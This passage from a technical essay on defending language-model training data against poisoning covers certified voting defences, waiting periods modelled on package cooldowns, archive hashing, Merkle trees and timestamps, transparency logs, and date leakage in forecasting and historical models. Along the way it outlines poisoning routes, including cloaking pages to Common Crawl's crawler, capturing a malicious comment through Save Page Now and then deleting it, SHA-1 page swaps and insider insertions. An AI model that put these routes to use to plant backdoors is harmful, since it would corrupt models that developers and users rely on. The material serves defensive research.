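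Wang and Feizi prove a similar result for attacks of limited duration that could have happened at any time. A six-month attack can control at most six consecutive monthly models, so at worst it turns an 18 to 6 vote into a 12 to 12 tie, which is again safe if ties favour the original winner. This protection shrinks quickly if each model trains on more than one month of data. When each model trains on *n* months, an attack that lasts τ months can affect τ + *n* − 1 models. If each model trained on a full year, a six-month attack could affect 17 of the 24 models and overturn even a unanimous vote.

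They tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017, in 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could prove that a sizable share of the answers would withstand attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The method cost little accuracy. To find out how much history each model should have, they also measured the accuracy of single models trained on the most recent months:

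| Months of training data | All categories | World news | Politics | Travel | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.09% | 59.00% | 62.13% | 52.30% | 42.30% |
| 3 | 53.77% | 46.59% | 57.52% | 56.65% | 49.30% |
| 6 | 53.47% | 36.79% | 55.36% | 59.46% | 51.68% |
| 9 | 53.43% | 31.39% | 54.31% | 61.63% | 54.20% |
| 12 | 53.15% | 25.56% | 53.96% | 62.26% | 57.28% |

Adding older headlines improved accuracy on travel and college but reduced it on politics and especially world news. Some of the drop for world news may be due to HuffPost's labels rather than the news itself, because HuffPost used most categories in only some of the months. Overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed these differences.

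### Why voting is hard to use with language models

Wang and Feizi's voters were very small. An existing language model, RoBERTa, turned each headline into 768 numbers, and each voter was a single layer of weights that converted these numbers into a category. A month's headlines, about 2,700 on average, were enough to train one. A large language model needs far more. The 104 snapshots behind Olmo 3 averaged 93 million documents each after cleaning, so a model trained on one snapshot would have about 1% of the data. It would presumably be much worse, and the developer would have to run 24 such models to answer each question.

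All the voters were also built on RoBERTa, which had its own training data. The proof covers tampering with the headlines but not with RoBERTa, and a backdoor in RoBERTa could affect every vote. A developer who built 24 small voters on the same large language model would have the same problem, and the large model is the one the developer needs to protect.

Voting also requires a short list of possible answers. Two language models can both correctly explain how to adjust a hub gear without having a sentence in common. The developer could have them vote on one token at a time, but then hundreds of votes would all have to be safe.

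Repeated crawling complicates the rule about duration. If a comment that an attacker posts in one afternoon stays on the page, every later snapshot may contain it and every later model may train on it. To prevent this, the developer would have to date each passage by the first snapshot that included it. Continued pretraining would also break the guarantee, because each month's model starts from the previous month's model and can inherit its backdoor.

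Voting could still protect the small classifiers that developers use to filter web pages, because these classifiers take little compute to train and choose between only a few labels. To protect the language model itself, a developer who wants newer data has to rely mainly on waiting for others to find tampering.

### How long to wait

Let *c* be the share of malicious edits that people find and undo during the waiting period. For 250 to survive, the attacker has to make

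250/(1 − *c*)

edits. Assume, as earlier for the English Wikipedia, that editors undo half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The attacker then needs 500 edits if the developer waits five minutes and 2,500 if the developer waits a day. If a longer wait raised *c* to 99%, the attacker would need 25,000.

This assumes that every edit is equally likely to survive, whatever happens to the others. But large attacks are easier to find, because an editor who notices one bad edit can check the account's other edits or search for the same phrase in other articles. However, an attacker can choose edits that look harmless. If nobody would ever notice 5% of them, the attacker needs at most 5,000 edits, however long the developer waits.

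On the English Wikipedia, a wait of a few weeks is therefore probably enough to get most of the benefit, provided that the developer applies later reverts to the stored copy. Smaller wikis need longer, since 13% of the reverts across Wikimedia's projects took more than a year. On an abandoned blog, *c* may stay close to zero forever. The developer's filters are a bigger obstacle than any waiting period to an attacker who posts comments there, since each attempt has about a 0.13% chance of inclusion. For sites like these, a fixed date such as the end of 2022 makes more sense than a wait of six months or a year.

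### What software developers have learned about waiting

Evidence on waiting periods is better for software than for AI. Most programs use packages, which are code that other people publish in registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a package maintainer's password can publish a malicious new version, and automatic tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. Many developers therefore use a cooldown, a rule not to install a version until it has been public for several days.

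*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces the cooldown feature to 2019, when the update tool Renovate introduced it for reliability. Authors could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours, which broke any program that had already adopted it. Security became the main reason for cooldowns in 2025 and 2026. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists eight package tools that added one between May and early September 2026. In July, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for its update tool Dependabot (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

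People usually find malicious packages quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined, the attacker had less than a week before somebody stopped it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which registries removed several of the best-known malicious versions within hours. In one case, attackers replaced packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. InfoQ (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for only about two hours, but that this was long enough for automatic tools to propose them to developers.

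However, a wait of three or seven days would be far too short for web text. These figures include only attacks that somebody discovered, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. Victims and security companies can also notice a malicious package because it does something when it runs, such as stealing a password. GitHub published more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. Nobody seems to publish comparable warnings about poisoned web pages, which do no visible harm until somebody has trained a model on them and used the trigger.

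*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a cooldown works only because people without one install the bad version first and get hacked. It argues that this can't be a sensible or moral system for everyone. For packages, a fairly good reply is that security companies can examine new versions during the wait without anyone having to install them first. The objection is more serious for training data. A developer who waits six months can't count on faster competitors to discover a backdoor, because they may never find it in their own models.

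A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a contributor to Nx, a software project, installed a malicious package in May 2026 that was 77 minutes old. The project had set a seven-day cooldown, but its version of the package manager predated the feature and ignored the setting. The attackers stole credentials that contributed to a malicious release of an Nx extension a week later. The package managers npm and pnpm now stop with an error when a setting is unrecognised. Training pipelines need a similar safeguard, because a program that ignores capture dates would let new pages in without warning. The simplest safeguard is to reject every document without a capture date.

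GitHub exempts security fixes from its three-day wait, and developers of AI models could similarly exempt corrections. New text would still have to wait, but if editors revert a malicious edit, the developer could remove that edit from the stored data the same day. This isn't completely safe, because in Wang and Feizi's model, removing good data is also an attack, but planting a backdoor only by deleting text would be much harder than by adding it.

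PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). This stops an attacker with a stolen password from adding a malicious file to an old release that people already trust. PyPI knew of no confirmed attack of this kind when it made the change. An archive of web pages could adopt the same rule by closing each snapshot after a short period and putting late additions in a new snapshot with its own date.

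## Checking that an archived copy has not been altered

Closing a snapshot protects a developer only if its files stay unchanged afterwards. A dishonest employee, an intruder or a failing disk could alter a page captured in 2022 without changing its capture date. To find such changes, the developer needs a record of the files' original contents, kept somewhere that a person who alters the files can't reach.

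### How archives store a page

Web archives generally store pages in WARC files. Dublin Core, an organisation that develops standards for describing data, explains that each file is a series of records, each with a plain-text header followed by the content. The header includes the page's address and capture time. Archives commonly limit a file to 1 GB, so one file can hold thousands of pages.

*DOWARC*, a reference vocabulary for web archiving, follows the international standard in defining the capture time as the moment when the crawler began to fetch the page. This time comes from the crawler's own clock, which can be wrong. *WARC Implementation Guidelines 1.0* (Oury, 2009) recommends serial numbers in file names partly because a machine's clock may change after a crash.

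A record can also include a digest, which is a hash of its content. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017) requires the date and a few other fields but not digests, so an archive can follow the standard without storing any hashes.

According to the documentation for pywb, a program for displaying archived pages, WARC files have no index of their own. The archive has to build one separately. Each entry in Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* includes the page's capture time, location and SHA-1 hash, so a developer can fetch one page from a large file and check it. SHA-1 is an older and weaker hash function than SHA-256.

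These hashes are good at detecting accidental damage. Boxman (2024), in *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?*, described a record that no longer matched its digest and concluded that the damage had happened on the user's own computer. The hashes are much less effective against an attacker, because the digest is in the same file as the page, and anyone who can rewrite the page can also rewrite the digest.

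### Three archives compared

| | Common Crawl | Wayback Machine | Wikimedia dumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get text in | Anyone who can change a page that the crawler visits | The same people, and any reader can request a capture | Anyone who can edit an article |
| Can outsiders download the raw files? | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Do files change after release? | Common Crawl says it does not edit them | Hard for outsiders to check | Wikimedia deletes old dumps after about six months |
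| Removals | Left out of later crawls and hidden in the index | Some websites excluded from display | Deleted text is missing from later dumps, but other people's copies of old dumps remain |
| Published hashes | SHA-1 for each page | MD5, CRC32 and SHA-1 for stored files | SHA-256 for the newest exports |

The Wayback Machine is easier to poison than a general crawl because users can request captures. After the online magazine Salon announced its closure in November 2026, *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine*, by the anoni.net community (2026), suggested that readers save stories through the archive's Save Page Now service while the website was still up. An attacker could add a malicious comment to a page, use the same service to capture the page a minute later, and then delete the comment before anyone saw it.

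Removals from the Wayback Machine are also harder to identify. Volunteers maintain Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* (2026), but a list of websites can't show whether a particular stored page is still the original. Of the three, Common Crawl is the easiest for a developer to check because it publishes the files and a hash for every page.

### The dispute over Common Crawl's removals

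In November 2025 *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers who had asked it to delete their articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises the evidence. The magazine's reporter found many articles from the *New York Times* and Danish publishers still in Common Crawl's files, although Common Crawl had said it was complying with their requests. The storage system records when each file last changed, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016.

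According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, searching Common Crawl's public index for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, even though most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), writing for Common Crawl, denied that it had lied. He wrote that it can't edit published WARC files "without breaking their integrity", so it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public tools and indexes.

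Both sides therefore agree that the old files remain as they were. That is bad for publishers who wanted their articles deleted, but fairly reassuring for a developer who wants unaltered copies. The modification times are only moderate evidence of this, because they depend on the storage system and its administrators. The dispute also shows that the index can change while the files stay the same, so a developer should use the list of files as the inventory and keep a dated copy of the index.

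Press Gazette reports that lawyers for DCN, a publishers' association, are examining whether Common Crawl's statements to publishers were legally actionable misrepresentations. If a court ordered Common Crawl to delete articles from old files, the hashes of those files would change for a lawful reason.

An unaltered file can still be a poor copy of the page. Common Crawl publishes a list of known faults in its releases, including incorrect fetch times for some of the files in which websites give instructions to crawlers. It also truncates long content, which hash checks do not detect. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and is now 5 MiB.

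### Changing the display without changing the file

People usually read an archived page through a replay, in which the archive's software and their browser rebuild the page from stored text, images and scripts. An attacker may be able to change the rebuilt page without altering the stored text. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated such attacks on the Wayback Machine in *Rewriting History* (2017). In an example from the University of Washington Security Lab (2017), where they did the work, a 2011 snapshot of a website temporarily displayed content from 2017.

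The problem remained eight years later. TU Braunschweig (2025), a German university, announced that researchers had tested eight archives, including the Wayback Machine and Harvard's Perma.cc, and found all of them vulnerable to at least one of two kinds of attack. In one, the archive saves a script as part of the page. When someone opens the snapshot, the script loads current content from a server the attacker controls, so the attacker can change what readers see years after the capture without altering the stored snapshot.

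Hashing the replayed page and comparing the hash later produces too many false alarms. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* that conventional hash functions are unsuitable for replayed pages. One reason is that archives keep improving their software. In *The Disintegration Loops*, Nelson (2026) found clear differences between how Perma.cc displayed the same capture in 2019 and in 2026, although the source files had surely not changed.

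A developer who trains on raw WARC files avoids these difficulties. The hash covers the stored bytes, which stay the same however the archive displays them, and the usual programs for extracting text do not run the page's scripts. The difficulties return if the developer fills gaps in the dataset by downloading pages from an archive's website, especially with an automated browser that runs scripts.

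In the other kind of attack, which is more serious for training data, a website recognises an archive's crawler and sends it a different page from the one ordinary visitors get. Common Crawl makes this easy because its crawler identifies itself as CCBot so that website owners can block it. The club's guide could look normal to every cyclist who reads it but include a poisoned paragraph whenever CCBot visits. The raw file would then be a faithful copy of the poisoned page, with a correct date and a valid hash. Comparing it with another archive's capture from the same week might reveal the difference, but websites often change for innocent reasons, so a mismatch would only justify a closer look.

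### An archive that altered its own pages

An archive's operator can also tamper with its copies. To demonstrate this, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) set up a private archive and captured a NASA page about carbon dioxide. In August 2017 their archived copy gave a level of 406.31 parts per million. By October the same copy, with the same capture date, gave 270.31.

In 2026, the operator of Archive.today, a service with no connection to the Internet Archive, was in a dispute with a blogger and replaced an alias in archived text with the blogger's name. In January, the service had begun using its visitors' browsers to flood the blogger's small site with requests. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to drop the service, which the encyclopedia linked to almost 700,000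 times, when evidence of altered pages emerged on 18 February. Two days later, the editors agreed to remove the links.

Nelson calls this the first known example of a major web archive maliciously altering its contents. The operator later changed the name back, but the altered version survives because somebody had saved it in another archive, Megalodon. One Wikipedia editor objected that the decision came only hours after the report and relied on a single, unusual case. Mitchsavl argued that an operator willing to alter one page could use an automated tool to alter large parts of the archive.

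Wikipedia's editors were probably right to leave archive.today, since readers use archived pages to check claims. For AI training, the case is mainly a warning about archives that outsiders can't inspect. Nobody has shown that the operator tried to poison a model, and the known alterations were petty. But it is unclear whether the operator changed the stored files or only how they were displayed, and Nelson suspects that archive.today may not keep the original files. He thinks sharing WARC files is the best way to let people verify an archive, but says archives rarely do it.

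### Four files and one root

A developer can detect later changes by recording the hash of every file at capture and building a Merkle tree from the hashes. The tree combines them in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

Suppose that a snapshot consists of four files, A, B, C and D, and that the hub-gear guide is in C. Real SHA-256 hashes are 64 characters long, so this example uses small numbers and a toy rule that is easy to follow but would be useless for security:

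combine(*x*, *y*) = the remainder when 3*x* + 7*y* is divided by 97.

On the day of capture, the archive hashes the four files and gets 17, 42, 8 and 63. It then combines them:

- A and B: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which leaves 54.
- C and D: 3 × 8 + 7 × 63 = 465, which leaves 77.
- The root: 3 × 54 + 7 × 77 = 701, which leaves 22.

Suppose somebody adds a sentence to the guide two years later. This changes the hash of C to 31, the value for C and D to 49, and the root to 20. A developer who recomputes the root before training sees that it is no longer 22, and can find the altered file by comparing the four individual hashes with the original list.

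A real tree works the same way, except that each step computes *H*(*x* followed by *y*) with a function such as SHA-256. Anybody could find another file that gives a root of 22 under the toy rule, but nobody knows how to find a second file with the same root when the tree uses SHA-256.

The tree also lets a developer check one file without the others. To verify C, they hash it to get 8, combine 8 with D's hash of 63 to get 77, and combine 54 with 77 to get 22. The only extra values they need are 63 and 54. The number of extra values grows by one each time the number of files doubles, so a tree of 750 million files requires only 30.

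The hashes also need little storage. Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot contains 2.2 billion pages, which take up 382 TiB uncompressed. A SHA-256 hash for every page would take up about 70 gigabytes, and the whole tree about twice that.

### What a timestamp proves

The root is useful only if the attacker can't replace it, so the archive can have an outside service record it with the current date. *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* describes two ways to do this. One is a central timestamping service, which is simple but requires users to trust the company that runs it. The other is to put the root in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger with so many copies that backdating an entry is practically impossible.

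If a service timestamps the root at time *s*, it proves that all the files existed in their present form by *s*, but not that they did at any earlier date. Suppose the archive captured the four files in December 2022, somebody altered C in 2024, and the developer has the root timestamped in December 2026. The developer will submit 20, the root of the altered files, and the service will accept it as readily as 22. C will then pass every later check for alteration, even though it still contains the added sentence.

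The timestamp from December 2026 leaves four years in which somebody could have changed the files unnoticed, whereas one from 5 January 2023 would have left only a few days. It is still useful for detecting later changes, but a developer with a cutoff at the end of 2022 needs other evidence for the years in between. The best evidence would be a copy of the files, or a list of their hashes, that an unconnected group downloaded in early 2023 and has kept since. If it matches today's files, anyone who tampered with them after that download would have had to alter both in the same way.

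*Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a partial remedy. An archive can sign a statement that it captured a page in 2022 and have the statement timestamped in 2026. The timestamp doesn't prove that the claim is true, but it does prove that the archive made it by 2026, which helps if hackers take over the archive in 2028.

### The attempt to timestamp the Internet Archive

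In 2017 the team behind OpenTimestamps, a system for timestamping files with Bitcoin, timestamped about 750 million files in the Internet Archive with a single transaction. They didn't have to download the files, because the archive's public metadata included a SHA-1 hash for each one.

Peter Todd, who led the work, illustrated the danger by jokingly claiming to be Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. With the help of a dishonest administrator, he could have inserted a forged document into the archive, dated before Bitcoin's release. If every genuine file has a timestamp, the forgery stands out because it has none. But Todd also pointed out that somebody who had planned the fraud in 2008 could have obtained a genuine timestamp for the forged document, just as an attacker who plants a comment before a capture gets a genuine capture date.

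People can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but Todd considers the function good enough for timestamps because an attacker has to make both files together. This is slightly less reassuring for training data, because an attacker could prepare a harmless page and a malicious one with the same hash, let the crawler capture the harmless one, and swap them later. The risk is small, since the attacker would have to plan ahead and gain access to the archive's storage. Using SHA-256 avoids it with little extra computation.

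The files included raw web crawls, among them the Internet Archive's copies of Common Crawl data. Outsiders can't download many of the Internet Archive's crawl files, so they can't check the timestamps on those files. The project also timestamped whole files rather than individual captures, and its first run missed a full year of items and parts of two other years.

When verpcr, a Mastodon user, later asked about progress, Todd replied that there had been none and that the work needed the Internet Archive's cooperation. By then the page with the old timestamps had been down for more than five years. The transaction is still in the blockchain, but nobody can use the root to check a file without the other hashes that connect the two. A developer should therefore store these hashes with the data and in at least one other place.

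The forum post estimates that timestamping all 780 billion items then in the Internet Archive would require about 50 terabytes of storage and a five-figure yearly budget. Commenters thought the budget was far too low, since one full-time engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year and computing the hashes would require reading more than 100 petabytes. They are probably right about the whole archive. A developer protecting a few snapshots would pay much less, because they have to read those files anyway.

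Another commenter doubted the benefit because it would be very surprising if the Internet Archive had backdated anything. That still seems reasonable, but the archive.today case makes it harder to trust every archive as much as the Internet Archive.

### Independent copies and the check before training

A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but the developer needs another copy to restore the original. Common Crawl keeps its data on Amazon's servers and has also put its April 2026 snapshot on Hugging Face. The second copy would help if someone broke into one company's storage, but not if someone altered the files before Common Crawl uploaded them, so a copy that another organisation downloaded and hashed soon after release is better evidence.

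In LOCKSS, a system libraries have used for years, many libraries hold the same material and their computers regularly compare copies. A library whose copy differs from the others repairs it, so an attacker would have to change many copies in different places before the libraries repaired them.

The developer should do the final comparison immediately before training, since somebody could alter a file after an earlier check. This takes time because, as NDSA's *2017 Fixity Survey Report* notes, the computer has to read every byte. If a hash doesn't match, the program should stop and fetch the file from another copy. The developer should also make a new list of hashes after each stage of cleaning and check its intermediate files against it, because an attacker inside the company could add 250 documents to the cleaned text without changing the WARC files.

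### Public logs of datasets

Even a perfect hash check fails to detect tampering if the attacker controls the list of hashes. Someone who breaks into a dataset maintainer's account could give researchers the original files with the root 22, and give one company altered files with the root 20. Both sets of files would match the hashes that came with them, so neither the researchers nor the company would notice anything wrong.

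Carlini and colleagues propose preventing this with public logs modelled on certificate transparency, a system that protects the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The organisations that issue these certificates record them in public logs. Anyone can add an entry to the end of a log, but nobody can change or delete an old one without being noticed. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates wrongly issued in the site's name.

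For a dataset, the log would contain each item's address, caption and hash, or the root of a whole snapshot. The company that received the altered files would look up the dataset, find 22 instead of 20, and know that its copy differed from everyone else's. The log can itself be a Merkle tree, so users who saved an old root can check that the log still contains all the old entries. Users also have to compare roots with each other, because otherwise a dishonest operator could show them different logs.

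Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for the programs that download datasets, since a malicious version could leave out or replace items for selected users. They sketched these ideas but did not build a log. A log would not stop a maintainer from publishing poisoned data to everyone, and it is useful only if people check it. But it would force an attacker to make the altered data public, giving researchers a chance to find it.

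### Deleting a page without breaking the chain

Privacy and copyright law sometimes require an archive to delete pages. This conflicts less than it might seem with keeping a log that nobody can change, because the log contains only hashes of the pages, which can themselves be deleted without changing it.

Suppose that A, B, C and D are now four pages, and a court orders the archive to delete C. The archive deletes the text but keeps its hash, 8. Anyone can still compute the root from 17, 42, 8 and 63 and get 22. The archive then records the date of the removal and the reason for it in the log. A developer can verify the other three pages and see why C is missing. If somebody puts a different text in C's place, its hash won't be 8.

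This works only if the archive hashed each page separately. If it hashed whole WARC files, deleting one page changes the hash of a file that contains thousands of other pages. The archive would then have to publish a replacement file and a list of the records it removed. Anyone with a copy of the old file could confirm that the other records are unchanged.

A hash kept after its page is deleted can also reveal a very short text. If the page contained only a phone number, somebody could hash every possible number until one matched. The forum post describes mixing a random-looking value into each hash to protect private files, which would also work here. If the archive gives every page its own secret random value from the start and deletes that value along with the page, nobody can test guesses afterwards.

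Since 2025, Common Crawl has published a list of legal requests from content owners who want to opt out. A developer can skip those owners' pages when reading the archive files, without changing the files themselves. The list doesn't show which pages were skipped, however, so the developer should log each one. Otherwise, an attacker inside the developer's company could drop pages that contradict a planted claim, and nobody could later tell those omissions from the lawful ones.

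## Checking that a text was written before the cutoff

A list of hashes can show that an archived copy hasn't changed since its capture, but much useful text has no archived copy. If a developer buys a collection of news articles, downloads a forum or scans books, the only evidence of the text's age is the date that came with it.

A website's owner controls the dates at the top of a page, in its address, and in its metadata, which are fields for software that readers don't normally see. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl's news collection for June 2024 to September 2025. The articles' declared publication dates ran from 1995 to 2029. Most of the wrong dates are probably accidents, but a rule that accepts accidental errors would also accept deliberately false dates. Lu and Zhang therefore ignored the declared dates and used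 the time of the crawl.

### A page dated 2019

Suppose that the cycling club has a page about brake pads with the date 10 April 2019 at the top. An archive captures the page in June 2021. In 2024 somebody rewrites it but leaves the old date in place. A developer with a cutoff at the end of 2022 could now find three copies:

| Copy | Date on the page | Capture date | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived before the rewrite | 10 April 2019 | 2 June 2021 | Use |
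| Archived after the rewrite | 10 April 2019 | 20 January 2025 | Refuse |
| Downloaded today | 10 April 2019 | 5 December 2026 | Refuse |

If the archive is intact, the 2021 capture proves that its text existed by 2 June 2021. A developer who relied on the printed date would accept all three copies, two of which contain the text from 2024.

The developer should refuse today's download of a page from 2021, even if it looks untouched. Without a copy saved in 2021, the developer can't tell whether anyone has changed the page since, and a developer who has that copy can train on it instead.

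The date an archive captured a text can be years later than the date it was written, but never earlier, because an archive can't copy a page that doesn't exist yet. A rule based on capture dates therefore excludes some old text but admits no new text, whereas a rule based on printed dates can exclude old text and also admit new text.

### How often date filters let later text through

The best measurements come from research on forecasting. Researchers often test how well AI systems predict events by asking about events that have already happened and letting the system search only for pages from before a certain date. If a page with later information gets through, it can reveal the answer, so these researchers have good reason to count leaks.

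In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo with 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They generated 10 to 20 searches for each question, restricted the results to pages dated before the question opened, and downloaded about 100 pages. A language model then checked each page for information that nobody could have known at the time.

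| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages examined | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The leaks made forecasts look much better than they were. On 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer, a model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

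Some leaks came from pages that their owners had kept updating, such as a missile database from 2017 that included launches up to 2023. Others came from material around the main text. An article from 2016 contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page had a "last updated" date in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date after the search would not have caught this leak.

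The filters did worst with old cutoffs. On Google, about 46% of pages contained later information for cutoffs in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025, probably because the older pages had had longer to change. A search engine's date filter is therefore a particularly bad way to enforce a cutoff at the end of 2022.

These rates may be too high for the web as a whole, since pages about current events change more often than pages about brake pads. The model that judged the pages also made mistakes. Its scores matched human annotators' for 76% of 134 documents, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. But the audit could miss changes, because it could detect only those that mentioned something datable.

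Later events can affect which pages a search returns, even when every page predates the cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. They also warn that figures may be revised later. In 2002, Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer have the original numbers. A table of "2001 earnings" downloaded today may therefore contain figures that nobody had published in 2001.

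### Checking the content as well as the date

A common remedy is to have a language model read every search result and reject those containing information from after the cutoff. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OracleProto* by giving four models 300 forecasting questions and a fixed store of search results. The models scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher, out of 100, with a date filter alone than with both the date filter and this check.

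Not all of that difference came from leaks, because the content check also removed legitimate material such as schedules of future events. It kept only 40% to 43% of the results. In a separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed both checks, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the cutoff.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reported similar findings with another search engine, Brave. A second model reviewed 2,272 results that had passed Brave's date filter and labeled 341 of them as leaking. The content check had caught 320 of these, but it had also rejected 577 results that the second model labeled clean, including a page about the usual weather in Dijon that was rejected because it mentioned June 2025. The second model labeled about 1.5% of the remaining results as leaking.

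Other studies found fewer problems. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated in *AIA Forecaster* that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the cutoff, and excluded some websites with live widgets or constant updates. The estimates are hard to compare because the studies used different search engines, cutoffs and definitions of a leak.

Some researchers have gone back to stored copies. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had found faults in the date filters of search services such as Brave, so *FutureSim* used a fixed collection of 7.36 million news articles. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combined a stored archive with live web search. The archive held about 20 million news pages that Common Crawl had captured before 1 July 2026, and none of these needed a review. The live search reached pages that the archive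 lacked, but a model had to review nearly all of them. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages because they contained later information or their timing was unclear.

### Models that must not know the future

Economists who test language models on past events have a similar problem, which they call lookahead bias. Yan and Tang's conference poster on *DatedGPT* describes an experiment in which a model had to predict companies' risks for 2020 from conversations with investors in 2019. The model mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its answers, although the term didn't exist in 2019. A model like this could appear to predict share prices well only because it had read what happened.

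One solution is to train models only on data from before the events. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by crawl date and accepted that a page crawled in 2015 might date from the 1990s, since they only aimed to keep later pages out. A trusted snapshot cutoff uses essentially the same rule.

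Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on FineWeb, which was also the source of Yan and colleagues' data. They call FineWeb's dates publication dates, but these are crawl dates. The mistake doesn't harm their models, because a page can't be crawled before it is published. But someone who took the description literally and applied the same method to real publication dates would let in pages that were published before the cutoff and rewritten after it.

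To answer questions properly, a model needs examples of instructions and good responses as well as web pages. These examples were harder to handle than the web pages because most collections of them are recent. Kelly and colleagues removed examples that mentioned events after the cutoff from existing collections. The collections shrank by 11%, from about 742,000 examples to 660,000, though some of this may be due to separate filters for length and language.

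Yan and colleagues thought that later knowledge in existing examples would be too hard to find, so they made new ones from each year's web pages. A 2026 model wrote the questions and answers, but it could use only words from the source page and a short list of words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A program rejected any pair that broke this rule. The restriction doesn't seem to have done much harm, because tuning Kelly and colleagues' 2024 model on these examples raised its average score on standard tests from 40.3 to 44.0.

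In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) treat the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on what can be forecast. Asking an ordinary model to ignore what it knows is easier but less reliable. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that modern models were unconvincing when prompted to write as people from the past, and that readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's output from real period text. They called training from scratch on period text "the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism".

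### Old books with wrong dates

That guarantee depends on the dates of the texts, which are harder to establish for books than for web pages. Libraries scanned their old books only recently, so a scan's date doesn't show whether the book is from 1913 or 1963. Researchers have to use the library's catalogue instead.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took almost 98% of their training text from Harvard's library. For a journal, the catalogue may give only the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913. Their model had learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced both to volumes misdated in this way.

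Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe similar trouble in *Introducing talkie* with a model that was supposed to have no information from after 1930. They trained a classifier to detect anachronistic documents, but an early version of the model could still name laws that President Roosevelt signed, and the larger version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They mention wrong catalogue dates, as well as modern introductions and footnotes, which can add later text to a correctly dated old book.

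The most careful checks are in Kocur (2026), *Wieszcz-XIX*, which describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Kocur searched the texts for later words such as "gestapo" and for signs of modern publishing such as ISBN numbers. Many promising words proved useless, including "Stalin", which was a surname in the press in 1914. Mentions of later years were also unreliable, since a loan from 1908 could run until 1968, and the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia.

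A modern book that avoids modern words would pass these searches, so Kocur checked where 3,978 of the scans had come from. Thirteen came from collections that lend out modern editions, and the archive's date field had flagged none of them. Translations were also a problem, because one library had classified them by the period of the original work. After training, Kocur found 90 texts that were certainly too recent, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Text from after 1918 made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection.

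### Avoiding the future and avoiding an attacker

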